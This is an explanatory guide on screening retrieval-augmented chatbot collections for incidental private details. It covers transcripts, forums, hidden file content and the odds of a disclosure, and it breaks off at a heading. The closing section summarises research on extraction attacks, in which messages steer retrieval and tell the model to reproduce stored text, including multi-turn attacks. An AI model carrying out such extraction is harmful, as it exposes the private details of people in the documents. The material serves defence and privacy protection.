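# Screening chatbot knowledge bases for private information

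## How an assistant answers from documents, and what an incidental private detail is

Many universities, public bodies and companies run chat assistants that answer questions from the organisation's own documents. These documents form the assistant's knowledge base, or collection. The assistant's operator is the person or body that chooses the documents and offers the assistant to users. Operators pick documents for their subject matter, but some also contain details about people that are unrelated to that subject, such as a student's name and medical excuse in a lecture transcript or a victim's address in a court file. Screening means checking for such details, and acting on any that are found, before the assistant can use the documents.

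The assistant uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue a passage word by word. On its own, the model cannot supply the date of a particular course's third quiz. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) provides such information by searching the document collection for passages and adding them to the user's question before the model answers. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens before anyone uses the assistant, and the other two stages run again for every question.

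### From documents to an index

All material must first be converted to text. For a master's course at Trinity College Dublin, O'Regan and Kokaram (2026, *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering*) collected lecture slides, announcements, program scripts and transcripts that a speech-recognition model made from recorded lectures. They added new material two to four times a week, which took about an hour each time. At the University of Delaware, Furst and Venkateshwaran (2026, *Stan*) transcribed 39 recorded sessions of a thermodynamics course, 35.7 hours of audio, in under 44 minutes. A transcript can be added to a collection without anyone reading it, so anything else the microphone recorded can go in with the lecture.

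Software then cuts the text into short passages called chunks. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance on RAG from Germany's data protection authorities, describes two ways to do this. The simpler way is to cut after a fixed number of characters, but the cut can fall in the middle of a thought. A language model can instead cut the text by meaning, which keeps related sentences together and improves the later search. The choice also matters for privacy because the assistant fetches whole chunks. If a chunk explains something and also contains a stray sentence about a student, the assistant fetches both. A badly placed cut can also leave her name in one chunk and her diagnosis in the next.

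Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The index is the searchable store of chunks and their embeddings. Because it keeps the original words, the embeddings don't hide any text from the assistant. In the papers they reviewed, Bodea and colleagues found no mention of protecting this stored text.

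### From a question to an answer

One question Furst and Venkateshwaran used to demonstrate their assistant, Stan, was "Explain fugacity." (Fugacity measures how strongly a substance tends to escape from the liquid, solid or gas it is in.) In a standard RAG assistant, the embedding model that processed the chunks processes the question in the same way. Real embeddings are long lists of numbers with no readable meaning, but two invented numbers are enough to show the comparison. In this example, the first number is high for physical chemistry and the second for course administration, and the question's embedding is (0.9, 0.1).

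| Chunk | Embedding | Distance from the question |
|---|---|---|
| The lecturer defines fugacity | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.14 |
| A textbook passage on phase equilibrium | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.36 |
| An announcement of the exam room | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.13 |

Distance here means straight-line distance, which for the lecturer's definition is √((0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.1 − 0.2)²), or about 0.14. The search fetches the k nearest chunks, where the operator sets k. With k = 2, it fetches the definition and the textbook passage but not the chunk about the exam room. O'Regan and Kokaram chose k = 10 after trying typical questions, and combined embedding comparison with a keyword search.

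The software combines the fetched chunks, the question and some standing instructions into a single prompt and sends it to the model, which writes the answer. Stan matches terms from the question against the roughly 1,500 entries in the textbook's own index instead of using embeddings, then works much like the others. For "Explain fugacity", it sent the model five index entries, four from one section of the book and one from a later chapter, but not the rest of the index or the text of the book. The model replied with a short explanation and page references for all five entries.

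The model can repeat anything in the chunks that the search fetches for an answer, but that answer cannot leak a chunk the search did not fetch. Developers often instruct the model to keep to the fetched text. *BLADE* (2026), a paper on an assistant for an undergraduate course in language processing, prints one such instruction, which forbids the use of any outside knowledge. The rule is meant to curb invented answers. It does not protect a student whose name is in the fetched text, because an answer that repeats the name still follows the rule.

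### Three conditions for an incidental private detail

An incidental private detail is information about a person that is in a document only because of how the document was made, that the assistant does not need for its purpose, and that nobody meant for the assistant's users.

Suppose a lecturer, still wearing the microphone after class, tells a student called Maria that she can have another week for her assignment because of her operation. The recording is still running, so the exchange ends up in the transcript, which the operator loads into the course assistant. The remark meets all three conditions. It is in the transcript only because nobody stopped the recording, it isn't needed to answer any question about the course, and the lecturer was speaking to Maria alone.

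Suppose the same fact appears in the department office's list of medical extensions. The office recorded it on purpose, so it does not meet the first condition. Loading the list into the assistant would still be a serious mistake, but it is simpler to prevent. The whole document is confidential, so the operator should leave it out and does not need to check it sentence by sentence.

It can be harder to judge whether the assistant needs a detail to answer questions. For example, the microphone might catch the lecturer telling a technician to ring her private mobile if the laboratory's gas alarm goes off, and reading out the number. She did not intend it for students. But if the course materials give no other emergency contact, the assistant needs that number to answer a question about the alarm, so the second condition fails. The sensible course is to find an official number and substitute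 it, so that the assistant no longer needs the private one.

The third condition depends on who uses the assistant. Suppose a teaching assistant has become a father and asks the lecturer to tell the whole class. The lecture recording captures the announcement only by accident, and nobody needs it to pass the exam, but the class was meant to hear it. The announcement is not an incidental private detail as long as only that class uses the assistant. It becomes one if the university opens the assistant to next year's students or to the public.

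Real course material also contains incidental private details. *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (2025), a study of automated teaching assistants, notes that students' forum posts contain names and grades, and gives the example "I was wondering why I just got a B on this assignment". The student mentioned the grade to ask about the assignment. Later students may well benefit from the question and the reply, but they don't need the grade or the name attached to it. The private part is a few words in a passage worth keeping, which is a common reason an operator cannot simply discard every document that mentions a person.

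The definition is narrower than some others in the field. Bodea and colleagues distinguish private information, such as a person's medical history, from confidential information, which parties share on the understanding that it will stay secret, but they treat the two together. A company's unreleased project plan is confidential and could leak from a collection in the same way, but it is not a detail about a person. Legal definitions of personal data differ again, and they affect the decision about what may stay in the collection. Private details enter collections in many ways besides an open microphone.

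### Leaks that screening would not have stopped

News reports use "AI data leak" for several different events, and screening the collection prevents only some of them. The differences are easy to see in the Trinity assistant, which keeps its text in separate places: a language model, an index of course materials, a database of students' conversations, and the files that staff prepared and uploaded. Screening aims to prevent leaks from the collection, in which text from a chunk in the index reaches an ordinary user through an answer.

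A language model can also repeat private details from its training data, the text from which it learned. The Datenschutzkonferenz explains that RAG software assembles the enlarged prompt anew for each question, and that the operator can find, correct or delete an entry in the index like any other database entry. Because RAG does not alter the model, deleting a chunk affects only the collection. Removing a person's details from a trained model remains a largely unsolved problem.

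It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an answer came from the fetched text or from the model's training. Some assistants use both by design. *Bridging LMS and generative AI* (2025) describes one that uses the fetched text when a question fits the course and otherwise falls back on what the model learned in training. A model may also draw on its training when it has been told not to. Stan's instructions told its model to use only the text provided, and the five entries it passed to the model held only headings, page numbers and section titles. The answer still opened with a definition of fugacity, which must have come from the model's training. If an assistant prints a private detail, the operator's best check is to search the collection for it. A match suggests that the detail came from the collection, though a widely published detail may also be in the training data. If there is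 no match, the detail came from elsewhere or the model made it up.

Conversations are another source of private information, because users type private matters into assistants and the service may store them. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) describes how a flaw in a toy maker's web portal exposed stored chats to unauthorized people. In November 2026, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reported that the cloud systems of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had exposed confidential user data, including data from users who had opted out of having it kept. In both cases the exposed text came from users, so removing private information from the document collection would not have prevented the exposure. The useful precautions are to limit what the service stores and what people type. O'Regan and Kokaram displayed a notice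 asking students not to enter identifying information, and found that students had avoided doing so in a sample of 100 queries. The notice may not fully explain this result, since there was no comparison group without it.

Conversations become part of the collection when an operator saves them and lets the search draw on them. A later user's question can then bring up an earlier user's words, a risk that Bodea and colleagues describe. Saved conversations therefore need the same screening as a transcript.

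Files on an unprotected storage server can leak without an assistant, because anyone who finds the server's address can open them. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported that in October 2026 researchers at Cybernews found 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, in a publicly accessible storage area belonging to 302.ai, a service that connects customers to other companies' models. The files went offline after the researchers contacted the company. The researchers found no evidence that anyone with malicious intent had opened or downloaded them.

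These categories can overlap, since one describes what was exposed and another describes how. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes a badly configured database that let an outside researcher read people's complete chat histories with an app called Chat & Ask AI. This case involved both exposed conversations and unprotected storage. A document collection can be exposed in the same way if the operator leaves its source files on an open server. Screening would reduce the harm only if the operator had also removed the unscreened originals.

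### The example assistant

The worked examples from here on use an invented course assistant. Its collection has 10,000 chunks, of which 200, or 2 per cent, contain an incidental private detail. Students ask it 2,000 questions a term. These figures are also invented, though two of them can be compared with real courses.

The number of questions is realistic for a well-used assistant. The 43 students at Trinity asked 1,889 questions in seven weeks, while *Detecting Knowledge Gaps from Conversational AI Interactions Using Curriculum Prerequisite Graphs* (2026) reports 1,340 questions from 164 students on an online graduate course. Demand can be very uneven. At Trinity, 724 of the questions came on the day of a single exam. A weekly average would hide the days when a leak could reach many students before anyone noticed it.

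The collection is large for one term of one course. Furst and Venkateshwaran had 35 full lecture transcripts of about 13,000 tokens each, a token being a word or part of a word. Assuming 200 tokens per chunk, that makes roughly 2,300 chunks. The example therefore fits a course that has kept several years of transcripts, plus its slides and forum threads. The figure of 200 private details has not been checked against a real course in this way, and is a round number to keep the arithmetic simple.

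Later calculations use the 10,000 chunks and the 2,000 questions to estimate how many answers in a term would draw on a chunk containing a private detail. The 200 details are used to compare screening methods by how many details each method finds and how many false alarms staff must read through. The same figures help estimate how many test questions an operator would need before release to have a fair chance of catching what screening missed. An operator can substitute numbers from a real collection. With 20 private details instead of 200, the expected number of leaks would fall to about a tenth, provided that students' questions reached those chunks equally often.

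## Where private details enter the collection

An operator can find most of the places where private details get in by listing every source that feeds the assistant. For each source, the list should give its size, how new material arrives, and whether anyone has read it from start to finish. For the example assistant, with invented figures, the list might look like this:

| Source | Chunks | How it arrives | Who has read all of it |
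|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture transcripts, three terms | 6,900 | Automatically after each lecture | Nobody |
| Forum threads | 1,500 | One export a year | Nobody |
| Slides | 1,200 | The lecturer uploads them | The lecturer, except for old speaker notes |
| Announcements | 300 | Automatically | The lecturer, who wrote them |
| Sample student reports | 100 | The lecturer uploads them | The lecturer, while marking |

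The transcripts are the obvious place to start, because they make up 69 per cent of the collection and nobody has read them. But size is only a rough guide to how much private information a source contains, since a hundred chunks of student reports could easily contain more names than a thousand chunks of slides.

### Lecture transcripts

A lecture transcript usually also contains students' questions and the lecturer's stories. Furst and Venkateshwaran ran a language model over their transcripts to list both, so that the lecturer could look back on the term. A student may explain why she is asking ("I was in hospital on Tuesday, so I missed the first part"), and the lecturer may answer her by name. The lecturer's stories may be about a former student or a relative.

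Furst and Venkateshwaran recommend a microphone that the lecturer wears, because the sound is clearer and staff can process the recording straight after class. Because it moves with the lecturer, it can also pick up private conversations at the desk, such as the one with Maria about her operation. A microphone fixed in the room is more likely to pick up students talking among themselves.

Few people notice these remarks because reading transcripts takes so long. Six lectures that Furst and Venkateshwaran examined averaged about 7,400 words. At 240 words a minute, one transcript takes about half an hour to read, and a term of 35 takes 18 hours. A reviewer with limited time can start with the first and last few minutes of each recording, the breaks, and any stretch where students ask questions.

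Searching for the names on the class list is quicker but will miss some, because speech recognition handles unusual names badly. In the Delaware lectures, two different systems turned "Helmholtz" into "compulse". The software can also add names that nobody said. In an early test on one lecture, it wrote "Elizabeth." 37 times in a row, over 50 seconds of audio. Furst and Venkateshwaran found that these repetitions usually occur over silence, background noise or a student speaking quietly. Their clean-up program deletes the repeats but keeps the first instance, so a false name can stay in the transcript. A reviewer who finds an unexpected name should listen to the recording before deciding whose it is.

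Software that splits a transcript into overlapping chunks can also store one remark twice. *Mitigating AI Risks in Computing Education via LLM-Driven Lecture Video Curation* (2026) describes chunks of 12 lines, about 45 seconds of speech, each sharing four lines with the next, so about half of all lines are in two chunks. A reviewer who finds a private remark in one chunk should therefore check the neighbouring chunks too.

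Guest talks need a separate check. O'Regan and Kokaram mention guests from Netflix, YouTube, Meta and Sky on the Trinity course. A guest may speak freely about colleagues or clients to a room of 43 students without knowing that an assistant will later repeat the talk. The operator should ask what the guest agreed to, and show the guest the transcript if the agreement covered only the live talk or its recording.

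William & Mary, a university in Virginia, tells instructors to inform students that a class is being recorded, why, and who may review the recording. It limits access to students enrolled in the same class and asks for no further consent for that use. *Guidance on Recording Classes*, in the University of Pennsylvania's Almanac, has a sample notice warning students that the recording includes their participation. A student who has read such a notice expects only classmates to see the recording, so an operator who keeps transcripts from year to year should check whether the original notice covers the assistant's current users.

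Pausing a recording can keep private details out of it. A policy from EAC, an office in a Californian community college district, lets instructors ask students who record lectures to stop recording during confidential discussions. This helps when the instructor expects such a discussion, but not when someone reveals something private unexpectedly.

Some assistants take in recordings with little work by staff. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) describes a 2023 pilot at Deakin University in Australia, where the software transcribed the videos on the site of a 200-student course and then indexed everything on the site. At Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, an assistant called Lecture Recall automatically takes in transcripts of class recordings. Its answers link to the exact part of the recording where the subject came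 up, according to Wharton's *Lecture Recall for Faculty*. If an answer repeats a student's private remark, the link may let other students hear her say it.

Several of Wharton's rules limit who could see such an answer. Recordings stay closed to students until the instructor opens them, and an instructor who wants to use Lecture Recall must choose the "All Access" setting. Only students enrolled in a course can search its recordings, and their access ends with the term. The faculty guide does not mention checking transcripts for private remarks. Instructors may do so anyway, and could conveniently do it when they open the recordings.

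Other builders process recordings locally to keep them away from outside companies. *ALIVE* (2025) describes an assistant that answers questions during recorded lectures and transcribes them on the institution's own computers, so that no audio leaves its system. Furst and Venkateshwaran run Stan on local hardware for similar reasons. Local processing does not remove a name spoken in class from the transcript.

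At Trinity, there were between 14 and 28 hour-long updates over the seven weeks. O'Regan and Kokaram already call this a significant administrative burden, and reading one new transcript would add about half an hour. They describe anonymous logins, a university-approved cloud service and data protection advice from colleagues, but do not say whether anyone screened the slides, announcements or transcripts. Someone may well have, since a nine-page article about building an assistant need not record every step.

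### Forum posts, announcements and student work

Students often explain their circumstances in forum posts to get the right help. They may mention a grade, an illness or a disability arrangement, or complain about a project partner. The forum software exports thousands of posts as one file, so the operator may see only a useful archive of questions and answers.

In *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course*, Ma, Krone Martins and Lopes (2024) describe RAGMan, a system they built for making course assistants and used in a programming course of 455 students at the University of California, Irvine. They collected the previous year's forum posts, kept only those tagged for the relevant assignments, and removed personally identifiable information, which left 195 posts. Filtering by tag also helped protect privacy, because it left out threads on other matters, where a student might ask for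 an extension or dispute a grade.

Ma and colleagues do not say whether a person or a program removed the identifying information, or whether anyone checked the result. One person could have read all 195 posts in an afternoon. An operator who copies this approach should look for descriptions as well as names. "I'm the one who fainted in Monday's lab" contains no name, but anyone who was there would know who wrote it. Replies need checking too, because a classmate may have used the name that the operator deleted from the original post.

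The University of Toronto's *Preparing Content for Custom AI Chatbots*, a guide for instructors last updated in November 2024, suggests using lecture transcripts and forum discussions as chatbot material. It recommends that a person correct automatic transcripts, which would give that person a chance to notice private remarks. It also tells staff to remove "noise", but its examples are items such as formatting codes and emojis. The guide warns against putting confidential information into tools outside the university's protected systems, but it has no step for removing private details from documents the chatbot will use to answer students. The university may cover this elsewhere.

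Toronto's guide suggests replacing pronouns with names to make clear who "he" is, but this can make a private detail more revealing. Changing "He proved this in 1931" to "Gödel proved this in 1931" makes a transcript passage easier to find and understand. Making the same edit to "He's repeating the year" attaches a name to a remark that was nearly anonymous. The operator should therefore remove private details before anyone adds names, and names should be added only for people who are part of the subject.

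Announcements are easier to check because they are short. A lecturer writes them for one class in one week, and may include students' presentation times, a private phone number for a field trip, or the reason for cancelling a lecture. The class needs these details at the time, but they are still in the index the following year. An operator can go through old announcements by date and remove most of the expired ones, which also stops the assistant from giving students last year's deadlines.

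Sample student work usually gets into the collection because a lecturer wants to show what a good report looks like. The lecturer may not think of it as a document about a person, but it can have a name on the cover, a student number at the top of every page, a mark at the end, and thanks to a relative. A report on a hospital placement may also describe patients. The operator should check that the student agreed to this use, then check the pages and the file name for private details, because many students put their names in the file name.

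Students can sometimes upload files themselves. According to *CreateAI Builder*, Arizona State University's guidance on its tool for making assistants, a file that a student uploads in the chat is available only to that student and disappears when the session ends. It becomes part of the collection only if the staff member who built the assistant adds it. Other tools may keep uploads, so the operator needs to ask the supplier where they go.

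### Websites, shared drives and official records

Public bodies and companies often build a collection from their own websites. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds, can reach many pages that the current menu doesn't list. Old news items may lead to a list of prize winners with their home towns, a retired employee's mobile number, or council minutes with the address of a resident who complained about a neighbour. Staff may overlook these details because the pages are already public. An address on page 14 of old minutes is hard to come across by chance, but the assistant can produce it in answer to an ordinary question about noise complaints.

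The operator should ask for a list of every address the crawler copied, then look first at the oldest pages and at downloadable files such as minutes. The operator should also check whether the crawler had a password. Toronto's guide says that its chatbots cannot open web pages behind a login, but a crawler given a staff account may copy internal pages along with the public ones.

Shared drives cause trouble because people use folders for more than one purpose. A folder called "Public leaflets" may also contain a draft with a client's story or a spreadsheet of volunteers' phone numbers. Azure AI Search, the Microsoft product that O'Regan and Kokaram used, can read files from an online storage area and, according to Microsoft, processes every file there by default. The operator can limit it to one folder, exclude some file types, or mark individual files to skip. The safest arrangement is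 a separate folder for the assistant, into which staff copy only approved documents. If the assistant reads a working folder directly, any file a colleague later saves there can enter the collection.

Compressed archives and files inside other files are easy to miss. A reviewer sees one Word document, but it may contain an email that someone dragged into it, and the email may have attachments. Microsoft gives this case as an example of what its software treats as a single document. The reviewer needs to open each layer, because an attachment two levels down could contain private details even if the outer file has a harmless title.

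Support tickets are attractive because they contain real questions with answers that worked, but they also contain the customer's name, address, account number and sometimes a scan of an identity card. An email thread repeats the earlier messages under each reply, so deleting a phone number from the top message can leave five copies below it. Azure AI Search extracts the sender, the recipients and the text of attachments from emails, according to Microsoft's *Content metadata properties used in Azure AI Search*. From Outlook message files it also extracts the Bcc line, which lists people the sender meant to hide from the other recipients. It is often simpler to write a new question and answer from a group of similar tickets and leave out the tickets themselves.

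Official records, such as court judgments and documents released under freedom of information laws, can still contain private details even though the office that released them has already checked them. The office may have removed a witness's name from the list of parties but missed it in a quoted letter, or left in her street, job and age. The operator can test for this by choosing a few people whose names were removed and searching the whole set of documents for their initials, addresses and relatives. The operator should also check whether the office has since withdrawn or replaced a document, because the collection will still hold the old copy.

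Saved user conversations usually enter the collection because staff want to reuse common questions and good answers. Wharton's *Lecture Recall for Students* explains that staff can see what students asked but not who asked it. Ma and colleagues used no login but kept a log of all messages. Both measures separate a question from the student's account, but a student can still write "I'm Anna from the Tuesday group and I failed the midterm". Before reusing conversations, the operator should read the questions and check whether the software automatically adds chats or feedback to the index.

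### Hidden content in files

A reviewer normally reads a document as it appears on the screen, but the file can also contain text that the screen does not show. The assistant's software extracts text from the file with a program called a converter. Converters differ in how much of the hidden text they extract, so a reviewer can approve every visible page and still let a private detail through.

Author names are the private detail that most often enters a collection. BayLfD's *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a short guide from the data protection commissioner for Bavaria's public bodies, points out that Word and PDF files regularly contain author names in their metadata, the descriptive information a program stores with a file. These names are personal data whatever the document is about. The guide tells public bodies to check their sources for personal data,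 choose them deliberately, and anonymise them if necessary.

An author's name in a file does no harm when it belongs to a lecturer already named on the course page. It matters more for the sample report, where a lecturer may have deleted the student's name from the cover while the file still lists her as author. Azure AI Search extracts the author from Word, PowerPoint, Excel and PDF files, and the operator can store it in an index field. O'Regan and Kokaram do not report which fields they used. The reviewer can check the file's properties and then the document's entry in the index.

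Lecturers use speaker notes, which PowerPoint stores below each slide, as private reminders. One might read "Don't call on Tom, he has asked me not to." The audience never sees the notes, and a colleague who inherits the slides may not look at them. Apache Tika, a widely used free converter, processes speaker notes unless the operator turns this off, according to its manual page *Class OfficeParserConfig*. MarkItDown, another free converter, also includes them, under their own heading. Docling, a third, began extracting notes in 2025 and labeling them separately from the slides in April 2026, which makes them easier to leave out. The reviewer should either read every slide in the notes view or turn notes off in the converter.

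Comments in the margin of a document can be franker than the text. A manager may write "Is this the client who threatened to sue?" beside an anonymous case study. Whether the comment reaches the index depends on the converter and its version. In August 2025, a Docling user reported in a request titled *Extracting user comments from office documents* that the program ignored comments. Micro Focus' *Show Hidden Content* describes an export tool that includes Word comments by default.

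Developers have been adding support for comments because comments help users understand a document. Harvey, an assistant for lawyers, began reading them in October 2025 (Harvey, *Comments in Word Documents Now Supported*, 2025). Dedoc, another converter, began extracting them from Word and PDF files in June 2026 (Dedoc, *Changelog*, 2026). An operator who found a year ago that a converter dropped comments can't rely on that result after an update. If the operator then rebuilds the index from the same files, old comments could enter it for the first time.

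Tracked changes are a similar risk. When someone edits a Word document with tracking on, Word keeps the deleted words in the file until somebody accepts the changes. A reviewer using a view that shows only the final text may see "a patient" where the file still contains the patient's name. Apache Tika has a setting for including deleted text from Word documents, so the operator should check its value in the installed version. Tensorlake, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says that most converters drop tracked changes, but it advertises its own converter as keeping them, so an operator cannot assume that deleted text will disappear. The reviewer can switch to the view that shows all changes and accept or reject them before the file goes in.

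People hide spreadsheet rows, columns or whole sheets to make a table easier to read. A tutorial timetable may have a hidden sheet with every student's phone number. MarkItDown converts each sheet in a workbook and keeps "all cell data". Its documentation doesn't mention hidden rows, but hiding a row changes only how the table looks, so an operator should expect the contents to come through. Docling has marked hidden sheets as invisible since 2025, which helps only if the rest of the operator's software uses that mark. Operators should also check charts, because MarkItDown turns the numbers behind a PowerPoint chart into a table. A bar chart of each student's grade can become a readable list of grades.

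The last kind of hidden text is under black boxes in PDFs. A proper redaction removes the words from the file, while a black rectangle drawn over them only covers them on the screen. FindLaw reports that readers could copy the covered text out of some of the Epstein files that the US Justice Department released in December 2025. A converter that extracts the stored text can pick up covered words without anyone trying to uncover them. This can also happen with a scanned document if it includes a layer of searchable text that software made before somebody added the boxes. To check a PDF, the reviewer can select all the text on a page with black boxes, copy it into a plain text editor, and see whether the covered words appear.

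Opening every file in several views would take too long for a large collection, so it helps to find out first what the converter extracts. The operator can make a few test files and put a different nonsense word in each hidden place: "notesplum" in the speaker notes, "commentplum" in a comment, "deletedplum" in a tracked deletion, "rowplum" in a hidden row, and "boxplum" under a black rectangle. The operator then runs the files through the assistant's normal indexing and searches the index for "plum". Each word found identifies a kind of hidden text that reviewers must check or whose extraction the operator must switch off. The test takes perhaps an hour, and the operator can reuse the files whenever the converter changes. It covers only the file types and hiding places included, so a collection with many emails also needs a test email with a Bcc line and an attachment.

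## How a stored detail reaches an answer

A private detail in the collection reaches a user only if the search fetches the chunk that contains it and the model then repeats it. What the search fetches depends on the question and on what else is in the collection. Whether the model repeats the detail depends mainly on the model, its instructions and the wording of the question. An operator can change the likelihood of one step without changing the other, so it helps to estimate the two likelihoods separately.

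### Why the search fetches more than the answer needs

*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using staff emails from Enron, an American energy company, which became public after the company collapsed in 2001. A user asks for the dates of the PGA Tour Championship, a golf tournament. The search fetches an email that contains the dates, along with several email addresses, a street address, and telephone, fax and mobile numbers. The model's normal answer gives only the dates, so the user sees nothing wrong, but the contact details were in the prompt and the model could have repeated them.

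Retrieval brings in extra details like these because the index has one embedding per chunk, not one per sentence. Suppose a chunk has 180 tokens about fugacity and 20 from the lecturer's remark to Maria about her operation. Its embedding mostly reflects fugacity, so a question about fugacity retrieves the remark as well, while a question about student illness may miss it. The more useful the surrounding explanation is, the more often the remark is retrieved with it.

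Most assistants also fetch several chunks even when one would be enough. If the example assistant fetches ten per question, as the Trinity assistant does, and 2 per cent of chunks contain a private detail, then it will fetch at least one such chunk for about 18 per cent of questions (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 370 of the 2,000 asked in a term. This estimate assumes that the search fetches these chunks as often as any others, and that they don't cluster around the same subjects.

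In their January 2026 survey, Bodea and colleagues sort leaks by where they begin: in the stored documents, the database of embeddings, the fetched chunks, the answer, or the user's own prompt. They treat attacks separately, as deliberate ways of causing these leaks. The remark about Maria can get out without an attacker. It begins as what the survey calls non-malicious leakage, in which someone leaves a personal detail in a file without realising that the file will go into an index. If the software saves the answer, the detail can remain there even after its chunk is deleted.

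### The chance of a disclosure over a term

Let p be the chance that a question fetches the chunk with a given detail, and q the chance that the model repeats the detail once the chunk is in the prompt. One question then discloses the detail with probability pq and fails to disclose it with probability 1 − pq. If N questions are independent of each other, the chance that none of them discloses it is (1 − pq)^N. The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore

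1 − (1 − pq)^N

If p = 0.005 and q = 0.1 for one detail in the example assistant, about ten of the term's 2,000 questions fetch the chunk, and the model repeats the detail one time in ten. The formula gives the probability of at least one disclosure as 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The expected number of disclosures per term is one, but about 37 per cent of terms would have none and some would have two or more.

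These values of p and q are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the chatbot retrieves ten chunks per question, it retrieves an average chunk twice a term. A value of p = 0.005 is five times that rate, so it represents a chunk on a popular subject.

| Situation | p | q | Chance of at least one disclosure in 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular subject | 0.005 | 0.1 | 63% |
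| Average subject | 0.001 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Popular subject, and a model that rarely repeats asides | 0.005 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Popular subject, and an assistant that displays the fetched chunks | 0.005 | 1 | over 99.9% |

The last row applies to assistants that print the fetched passages under the answer so that users can check them. Users of these assistants see the private detail even if the model doesn't repeat it. The second row looks reassuring only for a single detail. If all 200 details were in average chunks, the expected number of disclosures in a term would be 40.

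The formula assumes that questions are independent, but before an exam many students ask nearly the same thing, so the search fetches the same chunks and the model may give nearly the same answer. Suppose each answer to the ten questions that fetch the chunk has a 10 per cent chance of repeating the detail. If the answers vary independently, the chance that at least one repeats it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If all ten students get the same answer, the chance is only 10 per cent, but a leak would reach all ten. The formula can therefore overstate the chance of a leak, and it does not show how many people would see the detail.

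Earlier questions in a conversation also affect later answers, because the software usually includes previous turns in the prompt. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, measured this effect for contact details that three older models had memorised in training. In ten-turn conversations with retrieval switched on, keeping the full history produced 3.6 to 4.9 times as many disclosures as clearing it after each turn. The retrieval collection contained none of these details, so the figure does not apply to stored documents, but it does show that the risk can change over the course of a conversation.

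A single average for p and q also mixes users with different aims. Most students ask ordinary questions about the course. A few may be curious about a named person, and someone may attempt an extraction attack, which means deliberately questioning the assistant to make it reproduce its documents. Suppose a question that names Maria has a 50 per cent chance of fetching her chunk, with q still at 0.1. Ten such questions give a 40 per cent chance of disclosure. That is well over half the risk in the first row of the table, which covers the whole term's 2,000 questions. An operator should therefore estimate each kind of use separately.

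### Extraction attacks

Researchers have studied extraction attacks most, partly because they know what is in the collection and can easily count how much of it comes out. An early experiment by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, used 500,000 Enron emails and 200,000 doctor-patient dialogues from the HealthCareMagic dataset. Part of each attack message steered the search towards a subject, and the rest told the model to reproduce the text it had received. The search fetched two documents per message. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

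Zeng and colleagues sent 250 messages on random subjects. Depending on the model and the dataset, between 54 and 116 of these messages produced an answer that copied at least 20 tokens from the collection. They then sent another 250 that targeted particular kinds of information. GPT-3.5-turbo returned 148 medical dialogues about chosen diseases and, from the emails, 205 personal details such as phone numbers.

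In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on 1,165 Wikipedia articles written after 1 November 2023, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They used 230 old trivia questions to steer the search, so the attacker needed no knowledge of the collection. They measured copying with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with 100 for identical texts. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 80 and the largest 90, while a large Qwen model from Alibaba scored 99.

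Qi and colleagues also attacked 25 customised versions of ChatGPT that people had built on their own documents, and extracted stored text from each within two queries. In a separate test, 100 queries recovered 41 per cent of a 77,000-word book but only 3 per cent of a collection of 1.57 million words. A large collection limits the share that an attacker can copy quickly, but the copied part can still expose a person's details.

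Qi and colleagues also recovered longer passages when documents were cut into longer chunks, and when the software cut only at the ends of sentences. Keeping an explanation together for the search therefore also makes it easier to copy. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise reports that extraction is sensitive to the format of the stored knowledge. Qi and colleagues found that fetching more chunks increased copying, but Zeng and colleagues found little increase between one and four documents. The two studies used different models and measures, so an operator can't assume that fetching fewer chunks will help much against attackers.

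Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *LeakDojo*. They ran six attacks of 200 queries each on four English collections, of scientific, medical, financial and Enron texts, with six main models and eight more in a smaller test. They counted a query as successful if the answer reproduced more than half of a fetched chunk's words in order, and they separately measured how many different chunks the search had fetched. The product of the two rates was close to the share of text that leaked. For one attack on GPT-5.1 with the Enron emails, the predicted share was 15.9 per cent (27.0 per cent times 58.9 per cent) and the measured share was 15.4 per cent. This supports treating p and q as separate factors, at least under attack.

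Some attacks work over several turns, using earlier answers to choose the next question. The most successful of these on the Enron emails obtained 83 per cent of the maximum text that 200 queries could have retrieved from an assistant using GPT-5.1, and 88 per cent with Google's Gemini-3-flash. Another attack, IKEA, uses harmless-looking questions that an operator reading the log would have trouble telling from a keen student's. It obtained only 15 and 23 per cent on the same emails, and about 30 per cent with either model on the financial texts. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, 2026) reports extracting half a collection with up to 6.77 times fewer queries than existing methods.

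Copying is an incomplete measure of harm, because a paraphrase such as "Maria had surgery" discloses as much as the lecturer's exact words. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested this with 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. Their filter removed copied phrases from the answers and reduced word-for-word copying of 20 tokens to zero. An attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous replies, still recovered 48 per cent of the hidden facts from one model and 32 per cent from a smaller one. An incidental private detail is usually one short fact, so tests that count only long copied passages will miss many disclosures.

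### Questions about a named person

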